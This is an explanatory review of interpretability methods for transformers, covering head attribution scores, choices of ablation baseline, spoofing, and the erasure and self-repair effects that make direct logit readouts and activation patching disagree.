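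The fraction scales down the contribution from the rest of the text to match the passage's length, so a head that favours the answer equally from every position scores zero. In an invented example, a 12-token passage in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit and everything else contributes 58.3. The 58.3 scales down to 0.23, so the head scores about 4.5. The score is positive even though most of the head's total comes from outside the passage, because it measures how concentrated the contribution is rather than its size.

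To test the scores, Gema and colleagues used NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a fact in a long text and asks a question the model cannot answer by matching words. They masked heads by setting each head's queries to an average, so that its attention no longer depended on the question. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B on 800 new trials. ROUGE-L measures, from 0 to 1, how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

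| 50 heads masked, chosen by | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads masked | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| The same contrast, using attention only | 0.148 |
| Token matching on ordinary retrieval tasks | 0.292 |
| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Masking up to 50 random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. Much of LOCOS's improvement over token matching comes from the contrast between positions, since choosing heads by attention with this contrast lowers the score to 0.148. The rest comes from the projection onto the answer, which does not always help. In Gemma-3-27B, masking 20 heads chosen by attention reduced the score to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. LOCOS did better in three of the other five models, and the two methods were about equal in the remaining two.

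The test may be circular, because removing heads chosen for raising the answer's logit will lower that logit. Gema and colleagues reply that masking the 50 heads with the most negative scores did little harm, although these heads also make large contributions to the answer, mainly from outside the passage. This control is weaker than it looks because a head that attends to the passage and lowers the answer's logit, as a negative name mover would, also gets a negative score, and removing it should not hurt performance.

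The other tests are more convincing. With the LOCOS heads masked, the model could still recall facts from training and do arithmetic, so masking had not disabled the model in general. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story. In five of the six models, masking also damaged retrieval where the answer could be copied word for word, so these heads also help with literal retrieval.

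The scores are less informative about individual heads. When Gema and colleagues patched the heads of Qwen3-8B one at a time, only two of the ten most important were also in the LOCOS top ten. A direct projection misses heads whose output becomes useful only after a later feed-forward block has processed it, and it can overrate heads whose contribution later layers cancel. LOCOS also ignores the final normalization, whose learned gain multiplies each coordinate by a different number and so could change the ranking. The justification for ignoring it, that it rescales all heads about equally at a given step, holds only for the divisor.

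### Heads that enforce the rules of Sudoku

A head that lowers scores does not necessarily work against the right answer. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step Sudoku solutions. Each of its 729 main tokens represents placing one digit in one cell, such as a 9 in row 3, column 5. The model solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

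In the middle layers, many heads attend mostly to one part of the grid, such as a box or three neighbouring columns. Kniazev and Fijalkow projected these heads' outputs onto the 729 tokens, after the clues but before the model places its first digit. For a head that attends to three columns, they compared puzzles in which one of the columns already contained a given digit with puzzles in which it did not. If the digit was there, the head lowered that digit's score in every cell of the column and slightly raised it in the other two. If the digit was missing, the head raised its score throughout the column. Heads for rows and boxes behaved the same way.

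To check this, they replaced the outputs of three such heads with their averages over 1,280 puzzles and measured the change in the logits of illegal placements. The control for each head was a region of the same type that the head does not specialize in.

| Head | Region | Change in its own region | Change in the control region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | columns 4–6 | +1.426 | −0.170 |
| 5.8 | rows 7–9 | +1.690 | −0.216 |
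| 6.3 | box 5 | +0.937 | −0.108 |

When a head's output was averaged, the model gave more weight to illegal moves in that head's region and slightly less to those in the control region. This supports the direction and location of the effect suggested by the readout. The sizes need not match the direct projections, because the intervention measures total effects. These effects are also small compared with the logit of about 17 that the model typically gives its top choice, so averaging one head's output would rarely be enough to cause an illegal move.

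Some of the readout's uniformity across a row or column could come from overlap between unembedding vectors, without the head acting on each cell separately. The vectors for the same digit in two cells of the same row have a cosine similarity of about 0.2, or 0.37 if the cells also share a box, while vectors for unrelated placements are nearly perpendicular. A head output that lowers a digit in one cell will therefore tend to lower it in related cells too.

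## Choosing the neutral value for masked components

To check what their Sudoku heads did, Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced each head's output with its average over many puzzles. In the name-completion study, Wang and colleagues instead used the head's output on a prompt with other names. Both are neutral values, but they are not equivalent, and the choice can change a component's measured importance several times over. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compared the common choices and proposed a new one. The main candidates are:

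- zero
- the component's average over the inputs of the task
- its value on a random other input
- its value on a matched counterfactual input, which keeps most of the wording but changes the detail that the task depends on
- a constant fitted to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the originals, which is Li and Janson's proposal

Setting a masked component to zero may remove an average value that the model relies on, a problem Belrose and colleagues raised about the logit lens. A transformer has no null value for a component's output, as Oskin (2026) puts it in *Through the Looking Glass*. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary for the model, but uses it and repeats the main experiments with averages as a check.

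Training with dropout, which sets random components to zero, could create a true null value because the rest of the model learns to treat zero as "missing". Li and Janson advise against this because it changes the model under study. Dropout also favors spreading the same computation over many components, which makes each of them harder to interpret.

### Deletion and spoofing

Replacing a component's value can do damage by deleting information about the current input that later layers use. It can also insert new information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The inserted value may cause the model to treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict the other components, so that later layers receive a combination of values that did not occur in training.

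In their example, two inputs are equally common, and a model relies on one component to tell them apart. The correct predictions are (1, 0) for the first input and (0, 1) for the second. The loss is the KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Without the component's information, a sensible prediction would be (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. But if the component's value from the second input is used when the model runs on the first, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite. Both cases lack the same information, so spoofing accounts for the entire difference in loss.

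Replacing a component with its average can also give the later layers misleading information. Suppose a component equals +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, and the later layers use only its square. The square is always 1, so the component gives them no information about the input. But its average is 0, and the square of 0 is a value the later layers have never received. Masking with the average would therefore make the component look important, while masking with a constant of 1 would leave the output unchanged.

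### The fitted constant

Let $M(x)$ be the model's prediction on input $x$, and $M_A(x,a)$ its prediction when component $A$ has the value $a$ instead of its real one. Li and Janson define the optimal constant as

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence from the model's original prediction and the average runs over the inputs of the task. The remaining loss, $g(a^*)$, is their measure of the component's importance. They call it the loss gap.

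No replacement chosen independently of the input can give a smaller gap than the optimal constant $a^*$. Zero and the average are constants, so their gaps are values of $g$, and $g(a^*)$ is the smallest value of $g$. If a method draws its replacement at random, its gap is the average of $g$ over the draws, which cannot be below the minimum. Since the optimal constant also removes everything the component conveyed about the input, Li and Janson attribute any excess over $g(a^*)$ to spoofing. The argument does not apply to counterfactual inputs, because their values depend on the original input.

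If the rest of the model were a fixed linear function of the component and the loss were squared error, $a^*$ would be the component's average value. Real models are far from linear and there is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the average and improve it by gradient descent.

### The test on GPT-2 Small

Li and Janson masked each of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn on the name-completion prompts. They compared every method with counterfactual inputs, which replace the original names with random new ones, because they considered this the best earlier method where available. The last column gives the optimal constant's loss gap as a share of each method's gap, for the median component.

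| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Mean loss gap | Share left under the optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Average | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Random other input | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Average over counterfactual inputs | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual input | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

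For the median component, spoofing accounted for about 89% of the effect measured with zero and two thirds of the effect measured with the average. The optimal constant also gives the ranking closest to the one from counterfactual inputs, though this doesn't prove that either ranking is right. The two methods disagree more than one would expect from the correlation. Their gaps are similar for the median component, but the mean gap is over eight times as large with counterfactual inputs, so they must differ greatly on some components.

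GPT-2 may also be an unusually bad case for zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that the accuracy lost under zero and the accuracy lost under averages had a correlation of 0.988 or higher in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, whose average activations are close to zero. The correlation was only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), masking five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 with zero and 36.3 with averages, compared with about 6 for five random heads. Neither study tried a fitted constant, so both averages and zeros could still be spoofing in these newer models.

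Part of the damage may come from how far the replacement moves the stream. A value from a random other input lies about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far from the real value as the average does, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of one draw. Kousar and Zia (2026) controlled for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* by shuffling the coordinates of the change that averaging makes to a block's output. Shuffling keeps the size of the change but destroys its relation to what the block computed.

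In the smallest version of MambaVision, an image classifier, the shuffled change reduced accuracy almost exactly as much as the real one. The two differed by an average of 0.016 percentage points, while the average loss per block was 0.34 points. In DeiT-Small, a plain transformer, they differed by up to 8.75 points in a single layer, so the control can detect a difference when there is one.

### Masking everything but one component

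Readouts through the output head usually mask every component except one. If the later components are held constant, the final stream is $c(x)+b$, where $c(x)$ is the component being read and $b$ is the sum of the replacement values. The head's output depends on the replacement values only through $b$, so choosing neutral values means choosing one vector.

If $c$ never changed, the model would give the same prediction for every input. The average of the original predictions has the lowest average KL divergence from them, so the fitted $b$ would bring the model as close to that average as the output head allows. With 100 equally common names, each name would get about 1%. If a name rises well above 1% on a particular prompt, $c$ must be the cause. On ordinary text, the same procedure would favour common words such as "the". The fitted constant and the readout therefore both depend on the task.

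Choosing a neutral value is harder if the later layers still run, because they respond to the combined error of all the replacements. If 100 components each normally add 0.1 in the same direction, setting them to zero leaves the stream short by 10 on every input. Using each component's average instead avoids this constant error, but on a given input the components' deviations from their averages may still be in the same direction.

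Li and Janson measured the combined effect in GPT-2 Small, which they treated as a network of 32,491 connections. For each masking method, they ran a separate search for the 1,000 connections that best preserved the model's predictions on the name-completion task when the rest were masked. The loss with fitted constants was 32% lower than with counterfactual inputs, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with random inputs.

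The choice also affects how good Wang and colleagues' hand-built circuit looks. The best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the hand-built circuit's with fitted constants, while even circuits smaller than Wang and colleagues' had losses 84–85% lower with the other methods. Li and Janson conclude that spoofing had made the hand-built circuit look worse than it was, which is reasonable if Wang and colleagues found the right components. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) had already reported that this circuit's score depends on the replacement and rises with the number of prompts in the average.

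The best constant for a component depends on which other components are masked, so it can't be fitted once and reused. Li and Janson therefore fitted the constants while searching for the circuit. The loss used to fit them also matters. *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark, fits its constants to the language-modelling loss on the task's data, not to the model's original predictions. Li and Janson warn that with correct answers as the target, a masked model can outperform the full one, for instance by dropping a component that hurts on this task but helps elsewhere, even though that component is part of how the model answers.

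A prediction that survives the masking can also be misleading. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture and identified a small set of components behind each prediction. Masking that set changed the prediction in 74–81% of cases, whichever replacement values were used. But when Oskin kept only the set and masked everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases when the masked values were replaced with zero, 5% with averages and 3% with values from another input.

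Zero does best here for a bad reason, which is that the components' contributions to the predicted token's logit are mostly negative and zeroing removes them. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives the same warning about keeping a few attention heads and zeroing the rest. Zero can therefore exaggerate a component's importance whether that component is the only one masked or one of the few kept.

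Single-component effects also don't predict what happens when many components are masked. Masking all six attention blocks in the smallest MambaVision lowered accuracy by 20.6 points, seven times the sum of the losses from masking each block separately. Shuffled changes of the same size, aligned across blocks as the real ones are, lowered accuracy by only 2.5 times the sum of their separate losses. Most of the extra damage therefore seems to come from losing content that the blocks supplied for one another, which a better constant would not restore.

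In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the measured effect of patching one component includes its interactions with other components, and that these interactions grow with the distance between the original and replacement values. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) adds that patching one site at a time generally cannot show whether two heads interact.

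### Restoring one component at a time

Li and Janson also tried the reverse experiment, in which they removed information from the input and restored one part of the model. In prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", they replaced the subject's embeddings, then restored the original outputs of five neighbouring attention layers of GPT-2 XL at the last token. With the usual replacement, which adds random noise to the embeddings, the best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability of the right answer, and groups centred on layers 15–23 recovered 7.0% on average. Replacing the embeddings with fitted constants instead changed these figures to 42.6% and 1.7%.

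The fitted constants show much more sharply where the model retrieves the fact. However, Li and Janson fitted them to maximize recovery, so the higher peak is partly a product of the method. The drop from 7.0% to 1.7% is better evidence, since the fitting works against a drop.

### The case for counterfactual inputs

Counterfactual inputs let researchers measure a narrower effect, which is often the one they care about. If only the names change, the masked components still carry the sentence structure and the fact that a name comes next, so any remaining effect concerns the choice between names. The replacement values also come from real inputs, and values taken from the same input are at least consistent with each other.

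Suitable pairs of prompts can be hard to find. In a prompt about a conflict that began in 1889 and ended in "18", changing 1889 to 1801 makes any later ending possible and keeps every token in place. But adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later token by one position, so the components receive values meant for different words. Li and Janson give similar examples with reordered sentences and misspellings. Their main argument for using fitted constants on ordinary text is that a single constant works at every position, which avoids this problem.

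Counterfactual values retain some information about the original input, so they delete no more information than a constant does. But they did more damage in the circuit experiment, which implies that they also spoof. If some components carry "Alice" and others carry "Charlie", the model receives contradictory information. In a readout with everything else masked, the values of the masked components alone may make the output head favour "Charlie".

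### What a fitted constant can hide

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out that masking a component with its average keeps whatever the component adds to every input, while masking with zero removes that too. A fitted constant can also supply any contribution that is the same on every input. Suppose a head raises the logits of all names by 3 on every name-completion prompt. A constant can do the same, so the head's loss gap is zero, even if the model would no longer answer with a name without the head's output.

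Whether this is a fault depends on the question. Li and Janson want to know what the component conveys about the particular input, and this head conveys nothing. Someone who wants to know what the model needs for the task would get the wrong answer. Fitting the constant on more varied text would help, because the head presumably behaves differently where no name should come next. *Thinking Sparks!* uses zero partly because averages barely distinguished between groups of heads in a pilot test. That is a weak reason to prefer zero, since spoofing could also produce the larger differences seen with zero.

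Li and Janson acknowledge a further risk, that the fitted constant might preserve the prediction by activating a mechanism the model does not normally use for the task. They think this unlikely on complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms would waste capacity. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions do push activations outside their normal range. Even combining parts of two normal activations can produce an abnormal one. If normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The shift is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it can also switch on neurons that are inactive on every real input.

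In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such hidden pathways in four language models. They then ran distributed alignment search, which fits a direction in the activations so that swapping values along it changes the model's answer. On a task about "he" and "she", 81–100% of the search's successes relied mainly on the planted pathways when these drove neurons outside their normal range. Measuring simple distance from normal activations did not reveal these cases, which tended to be closer to normal than the genuine successes. A fitted constant may therefore be unsafe even if it resembles the component's usual values.

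Without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. But this check would miss almost any pathway whose values are normal individually but abnormal in combination. Liu and Chen did not test Li and Janson's optimal ablation, which fits a constant to preserve answers rather than a direction to change them, so its risk remains unmeasured. One of Liu and Chen's remedies might also work for optimal ablation. In GPT-2, penalizing abnormal activity in later layers cut the share of successes that relied on the planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

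## Contributions that later layers erase or replace

Even a well-chosen neutral value does not control how later layers respond to it, and their responses can make a direct readout and an intervention disagree. Sometimes a later component removes a vector that an earlier one wrote. This erasure makes the earlier component's direct attribution too high. In other cases, later components compensate when an earlier one is masked. This self-repair makes the masked component look less important than it was.

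### How much of a vector survives

A transformer has many more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues speculated in 2021 that some components free up space by clearing out what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a small language model with four layers, eight heads per layer and a stream of 512 numbers. They measured how much of a vector $b$ is present in a vector $a$ with the projection ratio:

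$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a head writes $b=(2,0)$ and the stream is then $(2,3)$. The ratio is 4/4, or 1, so $b$ is fully present. If a later head adds $(-1.8, 0)$, the stream becomes $(0.2, 3)$ and the ratio falls to 0.1. The ratio can also compare the two heads' outputs directly. Here it is −0.9, so the later head removed 90% of $b$.

Head 2 in layer 0 (L0H2) gave the most striking results on 300 samples of training text. Its output stayed almost intact through layer 1, then nearly vanished at layer 2's attention block, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of it.

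Opposite vectors alone don't prove that the six heads respond to L0H2, because all seven could be responding to something earlier. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input that the six heads use to compute their value vectors, but left it in the stream itself. After layer 2's attention block, 0.91 of L0H2's output remained in the stream, compared with 0.12 in the normal run. The ratio still fell in later blocks, so other components probably erase some of the output too.

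### Four misleading prompts

Direct logit attribution projects L0H2's output as if it reached the output head intact. The attributions still add up to the model's logits, because the erasing heads receive attributions of the opposite sign, but L0H2's own share is misleading. Janiak and colleagues compared L0H2's attribution with that of the erasing heads' response to it on 30 text samples, using the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens. The correlation was −0.70, and the response cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

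They then looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors consistently align with L0H2's output, and wrote prompts for which four of these tokens are the natural continuation.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| I went to university at Michigan | State | University | 1.89 |
| A Python class definition, then "def" on the next line | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
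| The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist | Church | church | 0.94 |

In each case, L0H2 gets a substantial attribution for the top prediction over the runner-up. When Janiak and colleagues replaced L0H2's input with its input from 300 unrelated texts, its attribution for "bottom" over "top" hardly changed. The attribution is therefore not good evidence that the head recognizes the phrase "on the top or on the" and helps to complete it. The other three prompts gave the same result. When the researchers ran this test on the other heads with the highest attributions for each prompt, those attributions changed a great deal.

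L0H2 therefore favours "bottom" whatever the text is about, so its score is not evidence of how the model completed the prompt. Subtracting the head's average attribution over unrelated text would also have revealed this, because the difference would have been close to zero. The researchers chose the prompts to produce a failure, so the results show that direct attribution can fail badly but not how often it does. They also studied only one head in a very small model.

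### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues found the opposite problem in 2022 in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit. When they masked all three name-mover heads, which write the correct name to the output, the logit difference between the two names fell by only 5%. Someone looking only at this result would have dismissed the heads as unimportant.

Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with the name movers masked. Heads that had contributed little were now the main contributors, and the negative name movers lowered the right name's logit less than before, with one of them, head 10.7, now raising it. The researchers identified eight backup name-mover heads among those that had taken over. Four of the eight attend to names much as the original name movers do.

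Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured how much the backup heads compensated. Masking the name movers increased the eight backup heads' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68 logits, while the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. They then masked the name movers again but held the backup heads at their outputs from the normal run, so that they could not respond. This lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, which confirms that the backup heads provide part of the compensation. The drop is only about half of the 1.11 logits that these heads had gained, perhaps because other components respond when the backup heads cannot.

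### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause, since disabling random components during training favours models that develop backups. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout. They named it after the monster in Greek myth that grows new heads when it loses one.

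They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner plays professionally, to measure how each attention and feed-forward block affects the logit of the model's top prediction. They measured the block's direct effect with direct logit attribution at the last token. They measured its total effect, which includes the response of later layers, with activation patching, replacing the block's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts.

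The direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers, and the two measures were poorly correlated in all but the late layers. One would have expected the total effect to be at least as large, because masking a block removes its direct contribution and may also remove input that later layers depend on.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues masked one block and measured every block's direct effect again. In one example, masking the attention block in layer 18 made the attention block in layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention blocks hardly changed. Many of the late feed-forward blocks lowered the logit of the model's top prediction in the normal run, but lowered it less with layer 18's attention block masked.

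Across all the prompts, when the masked block was in the middle layers, later attention blocks taking over and feed-forward blocks erasing less together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The size of this response was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, with 92% of the variance accounted for. At that layer, almost all of the response came from feed-forward blocks erasing less, and hardly any from attention blocks taking over.

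### Why the two measures err in opposite directions

A toy model from the same paper illustrates the difference. One component writes $x$, which normally equals $u$, and a later component adds $f$ in response, so the output is $x+f$.

| | Normal run | Component set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure, $f=-x$ | $u - u = 0$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ |
| Self-repair, $f=u$ only if $x$ is missing | $u + 0 = u$ | $0 + u = u$ |

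In both rows, the component's direct effect is $u$, and masking the component does not change the output. Under erasure, the direct readout overstates the component's effect because its contribution never reaches the output. Under self-repair, masking understates the effect because the component produced the whole output in the normal run.

Later layers usually erase only part of a component's contribution. Suppose a component adds 1 logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. Masking the first component also stops the response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, which is a fair measure of the first component's net contribution. But researchers usually count any difference between the direct effect and the measured drop as self-repair, so they would report 0.7 logits of self-repair even though no other component took over the first one's role.

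The shortfall alone therefore can't show whether a backup took over or an eraser stopped erasing. Telling them apart requires comparing the later components' direct contributions in both runs, as McGrath and colleagues did. An eraser's contribution starts negative and moves towards zero, while a backup's starts near zero or slightly positive and grows.

### Single heads on ordinary text

The studies so far used narrow sets of prompts, and the one on Chinchilla masked whole blocks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, masked single heads on ordinary training text, replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. They defined

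$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct next token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ the change in the masked head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 logits and masking it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and sizes, mostly for heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and very uneven. One head in Pythia-410M had a sizeable direct effect, but the size of that effect on a given token had no clear relation to the damage from masking the head. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the correct token's logit rose when the head was masked. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

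Some of it requires no response from any other component. If masking a head in the last layer changes the normalization divisor from $S$ to $S'$, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and masking the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half the loss. In one last-layer head of Pythia-160M, masking shrank the divisor on 91% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. Masking with averages shrank it on 99% of them, and masking with zero on 100%.

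Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. The figure is rough because the raw percentages for individual tokens were often extreme, so they capped each one between 0 and 100% before averaging. An average of 30% could also mean that normalization makes up for more than the head's whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and none of it on the rest.

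Feed-forward neurons make up another part of the loss by erasing less. When Rushing and Nanda masked a head in Llama-7B, one neuron out of the last layer's 11,008 made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on over 40% of the tokens they examined. The neurons that compensated varied with the text. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens. These top neurons can also give an exaggerated picture, because thousands of others change slightly in both directions and largely cancel.

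### Opposition that was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that "repair", despite its name, usually doesn't involve anything switching on after damage. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer.

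Instead of simply masking these neurons, Ahmad and colleagues varied their signal by degrees. At $\lambda=1$ the neurons have their normal value, at $\lambda=-1$ the value from a matched statement with the opposite answer, and at $\lambda=0$ the midpoint. They then measured how much each of 81 later units, mostly neurons and parts of attention heads, supported the model's answer. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a sloping line,

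$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\,\lambda .$$

Lines fitted at $\lambda=1$, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ±½ fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A backup that switched on only after a loss would instead give a flat line and then a jump. The slope $\gamma$ was negative for 52 of the units, so they were already counteracting the main neurons' signal in the normal run, and they counteracted it less when it was weakened.

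The same held for seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit. A backup head can count as an opponent even though it supports the right name. For example, a head with $\text{own}=1.1$ and $\gamma=-0.5$ would add 0.6 in the normal run and 1.1 at the midpoint, so it helps in both cases but helps more when the main signal is weaker.

This view could also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Masking with zero or an average moves the signal to a different $\lambda$ on every prompt, so the response varies too. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the response that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict the earlier 30%, because swapping in a neuron's value from the opposite statement doesn't necessarily shorten the stream, while deleting a head usually does.

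The evidence for a general law is still limited. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task in the four larger models, and chose units whose readouts contained words about truth or falsehood. The lines also held only within the normal range of the signal.

### Erasure in larger models

Erasure is common in larger models, and often much faster than in GELU-4L. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream, over about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 that reached −0.4 in places. If both vectors have the same length, −0.2 means that a layer removes a fifth of what the previous one wrote. Layers further apart showed no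 such opposition on average.

Patrawala and colleagues tested whether this was a direct response by rescaling one layer's contribution before it reached the next layer. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer's output pointed more strongly against it, and when they removed it, the next layer often added a vector in the missing direction, much as a backup would. They also analyzed how small changes to the next layer's input affect its output, and found that the layer cancels some directions almost completely and reinforces others.

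The pattern is strongest in the first two thirds of a model, so direct readouts of early and middle layers are the most likely to include contributions that later layers soon erase. Oskin found something similar in the model trained on GPT-2 Small's architecture. A vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the output head, while one added in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths.

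The other two families, GPT-2 and Phi, did not show the correction between neighbouring layers. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be the reason. GPT-2 still shows some erasure, since its negative name movers lower the logit of a name that other heads have raised. Much of this research used GPT-2, and the difference between families is a reason to be cautious about applying those results to newer models.

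### Self-repair in larger models

Self-repair may become weaker as models grow. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, masked heads that retrieve the right name in the name-completion task and split the result exactly:

$$H = D - R - B - N .$$

$D$ is the masked heads' direct contribution to the logit difference, and $H$ is how far the difference actually falls when they are masked. $R$ is the part restored because copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict, lower it less after the masking. $B$ is the net change in all the other components' contributions, and $N$ is the effect of normalization. In GPT-2 XL, masking ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair, with 0.32 from $R$, 0.51 from $B$ and 0.14 from $N$.

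They then removed a similar amount of direct contribution from six Pythia models. The last column of the table shows the fall when they also held the copy-suppression heads and the most responsive backup heads at their normal outputs.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Fall with responding heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
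| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smallest models, the repair more than offset the damage, so the logit difference rose slightly. In the 12B model, about two thirds of the damage reached the output. One reason is that the larger model has less suppression to release. Copy suppression normally reduces the logit difference by 25% of its final value in the 410M model, but only 5% in the 12B model.

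Holding the responding heads fixed made the damage considerably worse, so the larger models do still respond. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the responses are spread over more heads and partly cancel, but have not tested this. The trend also appeared in OPT, another model family, when they stored the heads' weights at lower precision instead of removing the heads. These results come from one task with templated prompts, so it is too early to conclude that masking is generally safer in larger models.

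Results were the opposite for another ability, continuing repeated sequences. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) masked the five strongest induction heads, which support this ability, in several models. The loss ranged from 63.7% of the ability in one model to 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 Large. Plain redundancy may largely explain the small losses, since many other heads could already have been doing the same job. In Pythia-2.8B, removing a group of 443 related heads, out of the model's 1,024, destroyed 97.1% of the ability.

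### Checking a readout

Janiak and colleagues recommend testing an attribution on varied prompts with different correct answers, because a contribution that doesn't depend on the text, like L0H2's preference for "bottom", then tends to cancel out in the average. They also advise using activation patching alongside direct attribution. For patching, Rushing and Nanda suggest using a replacement value other than zero, freezing the normalization, or patching individual paths instead of whole components.

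None of these checks reliably finds a backup that is inactive in the normal run. Gong and colleagues prove that such a component can look identical to an irrelevant one in every measurement of its activation, gradient and individual masking effect. They therefore mask each candidate twice, once in the normal model and once with the main heads already masked, and rank the candidates by how much the effect of masking them grows.

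This ranking scored 0.941 for the eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head of any other kind. The best attribution method applied only to the normal model scored 0.665. Masking other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are masked. Freezing the normalization raised the score to 0.983, which rules out normalization as the source of the signal.

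Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how much their direct logit attribution changed after the name movers were masked. This ranking did very well, scoring 0.971, slightly better than their own method. It requires knowing which two answers to compare, but the result suggests that the readout's main weakness here was that researchers had applied it only to the normal run.

The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Across four types of head, the ranking correlated only slightly with how much repair each head did (average rank correlation 0.12). In all eight models tested outside the GPT-2 family, the heads it selected filled out an incomplete induction circuit better than random heads did, but in three of them, adding the next strongest induction heads worked at least as well.

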